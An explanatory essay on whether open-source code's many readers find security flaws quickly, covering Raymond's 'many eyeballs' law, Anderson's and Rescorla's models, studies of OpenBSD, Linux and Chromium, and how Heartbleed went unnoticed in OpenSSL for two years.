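# Long-latent vulnerabilities in heavily reviewed code and the many-eyes claim

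## The many-eyes claim and what it would take to be true

The many-eyes claim is that when enough people can read and use a program, they find and fix its bugs quickly. The programmer Eric Raymond gave it its best-known wording, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The claim developed alongside open-source software, whose source code (the text that programmers write) anyone may read, change and share. Since the late 1990s, supporters have used it to argue that open code is safer, and some people now reason the same way about AI models that anyone can download. Critics point to serious flaws that stayed in popular open programs for years.

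### Flaws without symptoms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owners do not want, such as reveal a password or run the attacker's commands. A buffer overflow, for example, can occur when a programmer reserves memory for a 64-character name, then copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. The program works correctly for ordinary names, but a 500-character entry overwrites neighbouring data. A careful attacker can choose the new values so that the machine runs the attacker's instructions. John Viega, a security researcher who helped write the mailing-list program Mailman, reported in Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* in 2000 that buffer overflows still accounted for at least a quarter of all security advisories each year.

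Users have nothing to notice until somebody types the 500 characters. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier contrasted security with ordinary features in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (1997). If a word processor prints a page, its owner knows that printing works, but a safe that opens to the right combination may still be easy for a safecracker to open. Schneier concluded that no amount of general beta testing (trial use by volunteers before the final release) will reveal a security flaw. That is slightly too strong, since a user can trigger an overflow by accident and see the program crash. But it is usually right, because ordinary users have no reason to supply the inputs that an attacker looks for. A vulnerability can therefore be latent, meaning that it is present in released code but unknown to the maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Its lifetime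 runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it.

Somebody has to look for such a flaw to find it. In code review, people other than the author read code for faults, before or after its release. On a large project, each part of the code gets little of this reading. According to the programmer who blogs as antirez, Torvalds mostly does not read incoming kernel changes line by line; he deals with the maintainers of the kernel's various parts and judges whether a feature or direction is sound. Security audits are selective too. Viega (2004), in *Open Source Security*, noted that reviewers rarely attempt a full line-by-line reading, because nobody can hold a large body of code in mind in that much detail. They run tools that flag suspicious places and then inspect those places by hand. In fuzzing, a tester runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for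 crashes. A fuzzer would soon generate an overlong name, but it can easily miss a flaw that leaks data without crashing the program, unless the tester adds checks for that.

Disclosed vulnerabilities usually receive a numbered entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The catalogue opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives a record 48,185 for 2025. In June 2026 FIRST, an incident-response body, raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000, according to Salivio's *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (2026). These totals rise when people search harder as well as when programmers make more mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how many latent vulnerabilities remain.

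### Raymond's law and Torvalds's correction

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) compares two ways of making software. In the cathedral style, a small group works on the code for months between releases. In the bazaar style, which Raymond credited to Torvalds, the developer treats users as co-developers and releases constantly, sometimes more than once a day in the early days of Linux. Raymond tried the bazaar style on fetchmail, a program for collecting email, and had 249 people on his list of beta-testers when he wrote the essay. He first presented the essay at a Linux conference in May 1997, and O'Reilly printed it as part of a book in 1999.

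Raymond's line about eyeballs was his informal version of the claim. In the more careful formal version, he wrote that given "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", "almost every problem will be ..."

Raymond originally said that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands it, and added, "I'll go on record as saying that finding it is the bigger challenge." Raymond printed the objection, then said that finding and understanding both tend to happen quickly. In the later text of the chapter, *Release Early, Release Often*, he called the correction important but did not change the law. The correction matters a good deal for security because, if finding a problem is the harder part, a promise that the fix will be obvious to someone covers only the easier part.

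### Diagnosis, discovery and assurance

People who cite Linus's law have meant at least three different things by it. The diagnosis claim is that a large crowd will quickly understand and fix a bug that has already shown itself. The discovery claim is that many readers and users will also find the bugs that show no symptoms. The assurance claim is that years of open use without a discovered flaw are good evidence that there is no flaw. Somebody can accept the first claim and reject the other two. But the assurance claim depends on the discovery claim, because a crowd's failure to find a flaw is informative only if the crowd would probably have found one that was there.

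Raymond's essay mainly supports the claim about diagnosis. Beta-testers run a program and report what goes wrong, and characterizing a problem means describing the conditions under which it occurs. In 2006, a Microsoft employee pointed out on the company's security blog that the formal version never mentions visual inspection of code. Microsoft was competing with Linux and had an incentive to read the essay narrowly, but he was right about the wording. Raymond also endorsed the paraphrase "Debugging is parallelizable", which came from a reader, Jeff Dutky.

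Raymond explained the mechanism in a section he added to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* in September 2000 and kept in the 2002 text. A subtle error, such as one in how a program manages memory, can produce different symptoms on different machines, and some trails from those symptoms back to the error are far easier to follow than others. A lone developer may well start on a hard trail. If many people start at once, one of them will probably be on the easiest, and when that person reports back, the maintainer ships a fix and the rest can stop. Suppose one trail in ten is easy. One developer has a 10% chance of starting on it, but if twenty people choose independently, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Coordination takes little effort because the testers report to a core of typically one to three developers and hardly need to talk to each other. If a hundred people all had to confer,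 there would be 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to keep in touch.

This account of debugging is plausible, but it depends on having a symptom. People tracing a symptom know that a bug exists and can tell when it is gone. Someone reading code for a latent vulnerability has no symptom to trace, so they don't know whether there is a bug to find and can't tell when it is gone.

Some passages in the essay do touch on how bugs are discovered. Raymond quoted the software engineer Fred Brooks's remark that more users find more bugs, but his explanation was that more users stress a program in more different ways, which again means that they run into symptoms. His main evidence was that a system as complex as Linux, changed by so many people, would have collapsed under undiscovered deep bugs if the law were false. It had not collapsed, and it ran for months or years without a restart. But latent vulnerabilities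 would not have made it collapse, so a kernel full of them could have run just as long.

Raymond claimed much more outside the essay. In April 2000, after news reports of a backdoor (a flaw put in on purpose) in Microsoft's web server software, he wrote in *Microsoft -- Designed for Insecurity* (Raymond, 2000) that a backdoor would be unlikely to go undetected for even four days in Apache, the leading open-source web server. He argued that tens of thousands of webmasters had access to Apache's code and that many of them routinely looked over the changes in each release. Backdoors and bugs alike, he wrote, would have a "short, inglorious lifetime" in open code. This is the claim about discovery. He also asserted that Apache would never have such a backdoor, which is close to the strongest possible form of the claim about assurance. Three days later, in *Designed for Insecurity* (Raymond, 2000),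 he acknowledged that one of the people behind the backdoor report had retracted it and that the cause might have been a misconfigured server, but he held that his general point did not depend on the incident.

The idea that open code provides assurance came partly from cryptography. Raymond told the interviewer Nadeau (1999), in *Eric Raymond*, that cryptographers do not consider closed algorithms secure, because nobody has exposed their potential bugs to scrutiny, and that the same is true of closed software wherever security matters. Even if he is right, this does not show that open software deserves trust, since code can be open to scrutiny without receiving any. Miessler went further, judging Linux with Apache more secure than Windows with Microsoft's web server simply because so many people were looking for ways to attack it with the source in hand. The cryptographers' own standard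 is stricter. Schneier (1999) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that many experts need to examine an algorithm over years before anyone should consider it secure, and that having a bunch of random people examine the code does no good. He still favoured publishing all security code, as the cheapest way to attract the experts.

### The arithmetic of discovery

A very simple model helps in seeing what the claim about discovery requires. Let n people read a piece of code independently, and let each have probability p of noticing a given flaw. One reader misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reader notices is therefore

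1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this comes to 63%. The many-eyes claim is attractive because the crowd will more likely than not catch a flaw that each member would almost certainly miss. But n must count only the people who read the flawed part of the code. If only 5 of the 100 do, the chance falls to 5%.

Flaws also differ in how hard they are to see. If half of them have p = 5% and the other half have p = 0.01%, a hundred readers would find nearly all of the easy half and about one in a hundred of the hard half, or about 50% of all flaws. A thousand readers would find only about 55%.

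| People who read the flawed part | Flaws found if p = 1% for all | Flaws found if half have p = 5% and half 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 82% |

The mean p in the mixed case is misleading. It is about 2.5%, and if every flaw had that value, a hundred readers would find 92% of them. But in the mixed case readers quickly find the easy flaws, and it would take nearly 7,000 readers to find even half of the hard ones, which make up half the total.

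The same numbers also affect how much assurance a review provides when it finds nothing. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing one flaw, and that any flaw is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. If a hundred people read the code and find nothing, the probability of a flaw drops to 33% by Bayes's rule. If a thousand people find nothing, it drops to 31%. The first hundred readers almost rule out an easy flaw, but the next nine hundred add very little evidence against a hard one.

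### Conditions on the crowd

The values of n and p above are invented, and nobody can infer the real ones from a download count. A project can approach the better figures only if people actually read the code, can see the flaw when they do, and have different blind spots.

For three years, until March 2000, Mailman contained several glaring security holes in code that Viega had written before he knew much about security. He wrote in Datamation that anyone with a little knowledge and a standard text-search command could have found them in seconds. People had downloaded and installed the program thousands of times, but nobody reported the holes. Viega explained that programmers open source code when they want to change something, and read only the part they want to change. Everybody assumed that someone else had done the audit. *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow*, a page by the project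 behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, likewise suggests that few users ever read the code of even popular programs, and uses 0.2% as an illustration. At that rate, ten thousand users include 20 readers of a piece of code. If each has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 18%. A more popular program has more readers, but each user also has more reason to assume that others have already checked the code.

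Reading code helps little if p is close to zero. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin observed in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) that most programmers, however brilliant, have never learned security, and he thought people needed automated analysis tools as well as their eyes. Experts with tools miss vulnerabilities too. Viega described wu-ftpd, a popular file server of fewer than 8,000 lines. Hackers and auditors had examined it many times, yet several subtle buffer overflows remained in it for years. An analysis tool flagged one of them as possibly exploitable, but researchers studied the code for a couple of days and decided it was safe. More than a year later, an expert audit proved them wrong. Sometimes no single place in the code looks wrong. Two overflows in Kerberos, a system for verifying users' identities, were exploitable only in combination.

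The requirement that blind spots differ is the easiest to overlook, because the formula builds it in with the word "independently". Raymond relied on it, since he thought a crowd works because each person sees a little differently and uses different tools, so a bug that is deep for most people is shallow for someone. This is reasonable for users running a program on thousands of different machines, but readers may be much more alike if they learned from the same books, run the same scanners and trust the same well-known functions. In an extreme case, the 100 readers fall into five groups of 20, and the members of each group either all notice the flaw or all miss it. The project then has in effect five independent readers, and the chance of discovery is back to 5% even though all 100 read every line.

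A reader who notices a flaw may also keep quiet about it. Elias Levy, who moderated the security mailing list Bugtraq, objected in Linux Today's *Wide Open Source* that attackers, not peer reviewers, had been the first to discover many of the vulnerabilities in open-source software. Defenders sometimes learned of a hole only when they found an attacker's tools on a machine the attacker had already broken into.

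## The first tests of the claim, 2002 to 2014

Publishing source code makes flaws easier for everyone to find, including attackers. Payne (2002) complained that people had argued at length over whether this makes free software more or less secure but had presented few facts. Researchers began to provide evidence over the next decade.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

In 2002, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He developed the argument in a 2005 book chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

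He borrowed a model from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how often a product will fail after a given amount of testing and repair. Every bug in the model has its own rate, the chance that a single random test reveals it. If bug i has the rate E_i, it escapes t tests with probability e^(−E_i t). A bug that shows up in one test out of ten has a 37% chance of escaping ten tests, and a bug that shows up in one test out of a thousand has a 99% chance. The chance that the next test hits a remaining bug is roughly the sum, over all the bugs, of each bug's rate times its chance of having escaped so far. For a large program whose bugs range from obvious to very obscure, that sum comes to about

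Σ E_i e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t,

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Testers remove the easy bugs early, so later tests find less and less. Ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate only to a tenth. This agrees with a rule that engineers of safety-critical software had learned from experience: a system that should run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least 100,000 hours of testing.

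Now suppose that the owner keeps the source code secret. Outsiders can only try inputs and watch what happens, so every bug becomes λ times harder to find. (Anderson cited an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems.) The same t tests now do the work of only t/λ tests, which leaves more bugs in the program. But the attacker can't see the source either, and is also λ times slower. The attacker's chance of success on the next attempt is therefore

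(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t,

exactly as before. With K = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 tests, an attacker on the open program succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. The closed program has had the equivalent of only 2,000 tests, so an attacker who could read its source would succeed once in 2,000 attempts. Without the source, the attacker is back to once in 10,000. It follows that a thief who steals the source of a closed program gains a fivefold advantage, because the defenders did their testing without it.

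Anderson thus accepted part of the claim about discovery, since open code makes flaws easier to find in his model, but he denied that openness alone provides more assurance. He proved his result from assumptions and did not test it against data. He assumed that a program has enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that maintainers fix them at once.

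Anderson did not think real software meets these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics, under which every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue in ideal conditions. But when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue. He thought the theorem was useful because it showed auction designers which conditions to worry about, and he hoped his result would do the same for security.

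### Where the symmetry breaks

Maintainers often take a long time to fix a bug. Anderson cited a study of mainframe operating systems in which IBM fixed a bug the eighth time somebody reported it. Customers then delay installing the fix, because an update might stop a critical system from working. Openness can help attackers during such delays. When an academic publishes a new type of attack, anyone can read the Linux source code to see whether it applies, whereas testing Windows for the same weakness takes much more work.

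Other differences favour open code. Programmers may take more care if they expect strangers to read their work, which would lower K. Linux users may also be more willing and able to report a problem than Windows users who just restart the machine. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If more users meant more testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He thought it clearly wasn't, and inferred that Linux compensated for having fewer users through better code or better testing. This is weak evidence, since report counts also reflect how hard people search, but it suggests that the number of users is a poor measure of t.

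The testers' motives matter too. Anderson held that hostile testers find far more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. In the early 1990s, the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, worked hard to break the encryption. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had taken much notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the processors no longer gave much protection. They were not open-source software, but they show why a long period without a reported flaw provides little assurance if hardly anyone has looked.

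Defenders can search for far longer than an attacker and still probably miss the bug the attacker finds, because the attacker can use any bug. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who spent a million hours would find about 1,000 bugs, so they would have about a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker found. For an even chance, they would need nearly 700 million hours.

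This is an extreme case, but the disadvantage is worse if defenders look in the wrong places. Anderson wrote that a component's assurance depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, not on what "it might get in theory". Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and he doubted that they would give the Linux code for smartcard readers as much attention as an enemy government might. But he acknowledged that a large enough community may include somebody who enjoys even that work. The model can't determine whether such people exist for a given piece of code.

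### Rescorla's test for depletion

A long record of searching for flaws is reassuring only if the searching leaves fewer of them to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla asked whether it does. If a release of a program contains a fixed number of vulnerabilities and people keep removing them, new reports should become rarer as fewer remain. A steady rate of reports would mean that people have removed only a small share of the vulnerabilities.

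Rescorla, a security consultant, took his data from ICAT, an index of known vulnerabilities that the US standards agency NIST maintained. He selected programs with at least 20 entries, corrected obvious errors and dated each vulnerability from the release of the earliest version listed as affected. This left 1,391 vulnerabilities, which he analyzed in two ways.

First, he followed four operating-system releases, two open and two closed: FreeBSD 4.0, Red Hat Linux 7.0, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. He fitted a straight line and an exponential decay curve to the number of vulnerabilities found in each quarter after release. No system showed a statistically significant decline. The straight lines sloped downwards for every system except Windows, but each had a p-value of about 0.17, which means chance alone would produce a slope at least that steep about one time in six. A separate trend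 test detected a decline only at the very end of each series, where Rescorla thought the data too incomplete to trust.

Second, he grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the years, reports fell with age, but partly because a program released in 2000 could not yet have a five-year-old vulnerability. Without correcting for this bias, he estimated that half of the vulnerabilities disappear in about 2.5 years. He treated this as the best case for depletion, and concluded that the data were also consistent with no depletion. Severe vulnerabilities did not decline any faster.

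These results led Rescorla to question whether people should look for vulnerabilities in the first place. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds one. If the researcher announces it, attackers will exploit it on machines whose owners have not installed the fix, at a cost C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a cost only if an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p_r. The attacker then uses it in secret for a while, at a cost C_priv, before the public learns of it and the usual C_pub follows. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

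p_r (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, the chance of rediscovery, p_r, has to exceed 80% for announcing a flaw to do more good than harm. But if the supply of flaws is practically endless and people find them at random, p_r is close to zero and announcing the flaw only does harm. In that case, the claim about diagnosis could be true, and maintainers could fix every reported bug within hours, without making the program noticeably safer.

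Rescorla called his data set "in quite bad shape", and he could not measure how much effort people had put into searching. His failure to find a significant decline also does not show that there was none, particularly for FreeBSD, with only 39 vulnerabilities. But he had deliberately chosen several assumptions that favoured finding a benefit, and the benefit was still hard to see. He also pointed to OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, where people had recently found vulnerabilities that its developers had inherited with the code and missed in their audits.

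### OpenBSD and the case for slow improvement

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, objected that ICAT was unsuitable for this kind of analysis. People who report a vulnerability often test only the current version, so ICAT may list a flaw as much younger than it is. Its publication dates could be wrong by several months, and it omitted many vulnerabilities from before the CVE catalogue opened in 1999. Both men recognised that the error in the ages makes depletion look faster, so it can't explain Rescorla's result by itself, but noisy dates can hide a real trend.

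Ozment and Schechter therefore built a better data set for *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and covered fifteen versions, from 2.3 in May 1998 to 3.7. They merged reports from the project's own security page and four public databases, then checked old versions of the source code by hand to find when each vulnerability was introduced. They counted 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years.

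Of these, 87, or 62%, were already present in version 2.3, and Ozment and Schechter called them foundational. The developers had carried out an extensive security audit before version 2.2, so many of the 87 had probably survived a deliberate search for vulnerabilities. At least 61% of the lines in version 3.7 had not changed since version 2.3, so the old code's share of the vulnerabilities was about the same as its share of the code, and it was not obviously worse than the new code.

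People took at least 2.6 years from the release of OpenBSD 2.3 to report half of its foundational vulnerabilities. The figure is a minimum because it excludes vulnerabilities that nobody had yet reported and any time a flaw had spent in the code before version 2.3. OpenBSD also contained a flaw that went undiscovered for 27 years, until a language model found it.

The reports did become less frequent. Ozment and Schechter divided the study into two equal periods and counted 58 foundational vulnerabilities in the first and 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would plausibly produce. They also fitted seven reliability models, but only one described the data acceptably. That model estimated that reports of foundational vulnerabilities had slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42 days, and that people had found 67.6% of the total, which would leave about 40 still in the code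 after seven and a half years. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

| Release | Released | Vulnerabilities | Approximate years of data | Clear decline in reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris 2.5.1 (Rescorla) | May 1996 | 106 | 7 | No |
| Windows NT 4.0 (Rescorla) | August 1996 | 111 | 7 | No |
| FreeBSD 4.0 (Rescorla) | March 2000 | 39 | 3 | No |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 (Rescorla) | August 2000 | 51 | 3 | No |
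| OpenBSD 2.3 (Ozment and Schechter) | May 1998 | 87 | 7.5 | Yes |

The length of the records explains part of the disagreement with Rescorla. In OpenBSD, evidence of a decline began to appear only at the end of the fourth year and became statistically significant by the end of the sixth. Rescorla had about three years of data for each of his two open-source systems, so he could easily have missed a similar decline. But he also found no clear decline in Windows and Solaris, for which he had about seven years of data. That difference from OpenBSD could be due to the poorer dates in ICAT, or OpenBSD's developers may have been unusually good at removing flaws. Ozment and Schechter had chosen OpenBSD partly because a failure to find depletion there would have been a bad sign for other projects. Finding it there is much weaker evidence of depletion in projects that take security less seriously.

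The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Rescorla's most favourable estimate was a half-life of 2.5 years, and Ozment and Schechter's median was at least 2.6 years. These are different measures, but on either one, vulnerabilities run out slowly if they run out at all. Neither study could count the people searching or the hours they spent, so reports on old OpenBSD code may have fallen because few flaws were left, or because vulnerability hunters had moved on to something newer. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, later found that in the Mozilla and Tomcat projects, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell with the number of fixes. Changes in the number of fixes over time may therefore partly reflect how many people were working on them.

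It is also possible that only the easy flaws run out. Ozment found that people quite often discovered the same vulnerability in Microsoft products independently and within a short time, which should be very rare if everyone finds flaws at random from a practically endless supply. Rescorla had suggested that some vulnerabilities are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large remainder hardly shrinks. In that case, a fall in reports would be little evidence that the remainder was running out.

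In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and 263 vulnerabilities, and also concluded that the system became less vulnerable with age. Newer code was not necessarily more secure, so the improvement came at least partly from removing old flaws. This modestly supports the claim about assurance. Years of scrutiny seem to have made OpenBSD safer, but far too slowly for anyone to infer that a piece of code had no vulnerabilities because none had been found in it for two or three years.

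### Counting the developers

None of this work measured whether more eyes find more flaws. Meneely and Williams (2009) tried to do this for the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a version of Linux for businesses. They compared the project's version-control logs, which record who changed each file and when, with the list of known vulnerabilities. They reasoned that if Linus's law holds for security, files that more people work on should benefit from the extra attention, but that too many developers might instead make a file less secure. Meneely explained in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* that every additional developer makes it harder for a team to communicate, coordinate and pass on what it knows.

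Files that many developers had changed were much more likely to contain a known vulnerability than files that only a few had changed. Files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were also at higher risk. Meneely and Williams (2010) replicated their study, adding another 18 months of newly discovered Linux vulnerabilities and two more projects, the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. The association between developer activity and vulnerabilities appeared in all three projects.

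Long files have more room for flaws and also give more people a reason to edit them, so a link between the number of developers and vulnerabilities doesn't show that adding a developer makes a file less secure. Suppose that every 1,000 lines of code have a 1% chance of containing a known vulnerability, no matter how many people work on them. A 200-line file with two developers then has a 0.2% chance, and a 4,000-line file with twelve developers has a chance of about 4%, which is about 20 times as high.

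The amount of change is a similar problem, because every edit can introduce a mistake and a file that needs constant editing will have more editors. Researchers can adjust for both size and change, but the adjustment may be imperfect. Ozment and Schechter compared eight versions of OpenBSD and found no significant correlation between the amount of new or altered code and the number of vulnerabilities in that code, though eight versions are too few to rule one out.

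Attention is harder to adjust for, because researchers can only count vulnerabilities that somebody has found. The code that entered OpenBSD in version 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, five times the average for the whole study. That release introduced both OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter suspected that vulnerability hunters paid special attention to such code. If busy, important files attract both more developers and more hunters, they will have more known vulnerabilities even if they have fewer in total. The crowd would then look harmful in the statistics even though it was working as Raymond said it would.

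More fundamentally, Meneely and Williams counted the developers who changed a file, while Raymond's argument was about the people who test and debug what others have written. Developers who change a file can introduce flaws as well as notice them. Someone who corrects a single line counts as a developer of the file even without reading the rest, while someone who reads the whole file and finds nothing may not appear in the version-control log. Meneely and Williams therefore provided evidence against a loose version of the claim about discovery, that files with many contributors should have fewer vulnerabilities, but they did not measure how many people had read the code for flaws.

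### Counting the reviewers

Robert Glass, a software engineer, had already called Linus's law a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), partly because research on code review suggested that the useful maximum was two to four reviewers, with each additional reviewer finding far fewer bugs. One would expect this if reviewers mostly notice the same things.

An experiment can test how well people review code separately from whether anyone reviews it. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) paid developers to review the code of a small web application with vulnerabilities the researchers already knew about. No developer found all of them. More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

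This experiment directly tests the claim about discovery, under much easier conditions than most open-source projects have. The developers knew they were looking for security flaws, the program was small and they were paid to read it. Each of them missed something, but that does not refute the claim. If ten independent reviewers each had a one-in-three chance of seeing a given flaw, all ten would miss it less than 2% of the time. But false reports take up maintainers' time, because they have to check every report before they know which flaws to fix. The researchers could also score the developers only on vulnerabilities that somebody had already found, so an experiment like this can't show how a crowd would do on flaws that everyone, including the experimenters, has missed.

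A study of a much larger project helps to explain the surprisingly weak effect of experience. *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely et al., 2014) examined Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium records who reviewed each change, so the researchers could count reviewers separately from authors. Files with more reviewers were more likely to contain a vulnerability that review had missed and that was discovered after release, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had previously helped review fixes for vulnerabilities.

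Selection probably explains part of the result for the number of reviewers. Projects are likely to ask more people to review difficult or dangerous changes, which are more likely to contain vulnerabilities however many people review them. Controlling for file size does not remove this problem, because a short file can be dangerous too. Selection may also affect the finding about experience, since reviewers who have worked on security fixes may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Still, it would make sense for experience with vulnerabilities to help more than years of programming, given Bellovin's observation that most programmers have never learned security.

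## Heartbleed, 2012 to 2014: a missing check in code that few people read

Until April 2014, researchers had mostly counted vulnerabilities in bulk and explained little about how any one of them escaped notice. Heartbleed, disclosed that month, gave both sides of the argument a detailed example. It was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, the open-source library for encrypted connections, that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. The mistake was simple, the code had been public for more than two years, and a large share of the world's websites relied on it.

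### The missing check

When a web address begins with "https", the browser and the site encrypt what they send each other, following a set of rules called TLS. Few programmers write their own TLS code. Apache and Nginx, the two most common web servers, used the OpenSSL library instead, as did many mail servers, databases and firewalls.

The heartbeat is an optional TLS message that one side sends to check that the other is still connected. The receiver should send the same content back. A request consists of a one-byte message type, a two-byte content length, the content and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

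The sender of a heartbeat message states the length of the data in it. OpenSSL used that number to decide how much to copy into the reply, but never compared it with the amount of data that had arrived. Suppose an attacker sends the single letter "A" and enters a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The whole message is only 20 bytes long, including 16 bytes of padding. The server sets aside enough memory for a reply of the stated size, then copies in the letter, the padding and the next 65,518 bytes of its own memory, whatever they contain. It sends all of this to the attacker.

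Those 64 kilobytes might include another visitor's password or the site's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity. The attacker couldn't choose what came back, but could repeat the request. A malicious server could also use the flaw to read the memory of a visitor's device, if that device ran an affected version of OpenSSL. The fix was a single comparison that makes OpenSSL discard any request whose stated length is greater than the length of its content, such as one with a stated length of 65,535 bytes and only 1 byte of content.

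Heartbleed made OpenSSL read too much data rather than write too much, and reading too much normally leaves the program running as before. Ordinary software also fills in the correct length, so it does not trigger the bug. Millions of people could therefore use OpenSSL every day without producing a symptom for anyone to report.

### Two years in public

Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student, wrote the heartbeat code, and Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's few regular developers, reviewed it. Neither noticed the missing check. OpenSSL added the code on 31 December 2011 and released it in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012, according to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues. The paper says that a code review would probably have uncovered the flaw. Henson's ordinary review had already missed it, though a careful security review might well have found it.

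Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers that day and told OpenSSL's core developers on 1 April. The next day, the security firm Codenomicon independently found the same flaw, then reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April, 828 days after the flaw entered its code.

Nobody reported the flaw for two years, and then two teams found it 12 days apart. If people were finding it at random about once every two years, the chance that somebody else would find it in the 17 days between Mehta's discovery and the announcement would be only about 2%. It could have been luck, but serious flaws in Apple's TLS code and in GnuTLS, another open-source library, had become public shortly before, so several people may have started to examine such code at the same time. Others may also have found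 Heartbleed earlier and not reported it. Rescorla had argued that announcing a flaw can do more harm than good if nobody else is likely to find it, but a second team found Heartbleed before it was announced.

### Exposure and exploitation

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the bug was made public. They estimated this indirectly because many sites had installed the fix before their scans began two days later. The upper figure comes from the 60% of encrypted sites that supported the heartbeat, 91% of which ran server software known to be affected. The lower figure comes from the 32.6% that had supported newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat. About 73% of those sites ran affected software.

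Hardly any of these sites needed the heartbeat. Its designers intended it mainly for a variant of TLS that websites do not use, but OpenSSL switched it on by default, and site owners could turn it off only by rebuilding the library from source. Few people had given the heartbeat any attention before the announcement.

Attackers may have known about the flaw before it was announced in April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic recorded at three research institutions and on a decoy server in Amazon's cloud, covering several periods between February 2012 and the announcement. They found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed. This is good evidence that nobody was scanning widely for the flaw during those periods, but it doesn't rule out attacks at other times or on a few chosen targets.

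The first attempt to exploit Heartbleed in the recordings came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By the end of April, the recordings contained 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, although about two thirds came from a single service that people used to test for the flaw. Some attacks succeeded. In the most severe case involving Bitcoin, thieves took 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of the exchange BTCJam, which later restored the money.

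All of the hundred most popular sites installed the fix within 48 hours, but about 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Sites also needed to replace their certificates, the documents that tie a private key to a web address, in case someone had stolen the key. Dumitraș (2014) reported that over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued after three weeks. Among the sites that Durumeric and colleagues found still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those reused the same private key, which made the replacement useless.

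In an experiment, Durumeric and colleagues also emailed a random half of the contacts responsible for networks that still had vulnerable machines. After eight days, 39.5% of them had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those the researchers had not yet emailed. Heartbleed supports the claim about diagnosis, since developers understood and fixed the flaw within days, but machines remained vulnerable until someone installed the fix.

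### Why the tools missed it

A static analyser examines code without running it and flags places that look dangerous. To flag Heartbleed, it would have had to determine that the length came from an untrusted source, trace it through several steps to the copying instruction, and find that no code checked it on the way. This is hard in complicated code. An analyser that flagged every copy whose length it could not verify would produce so many false alarms that developers would soon ignore it.

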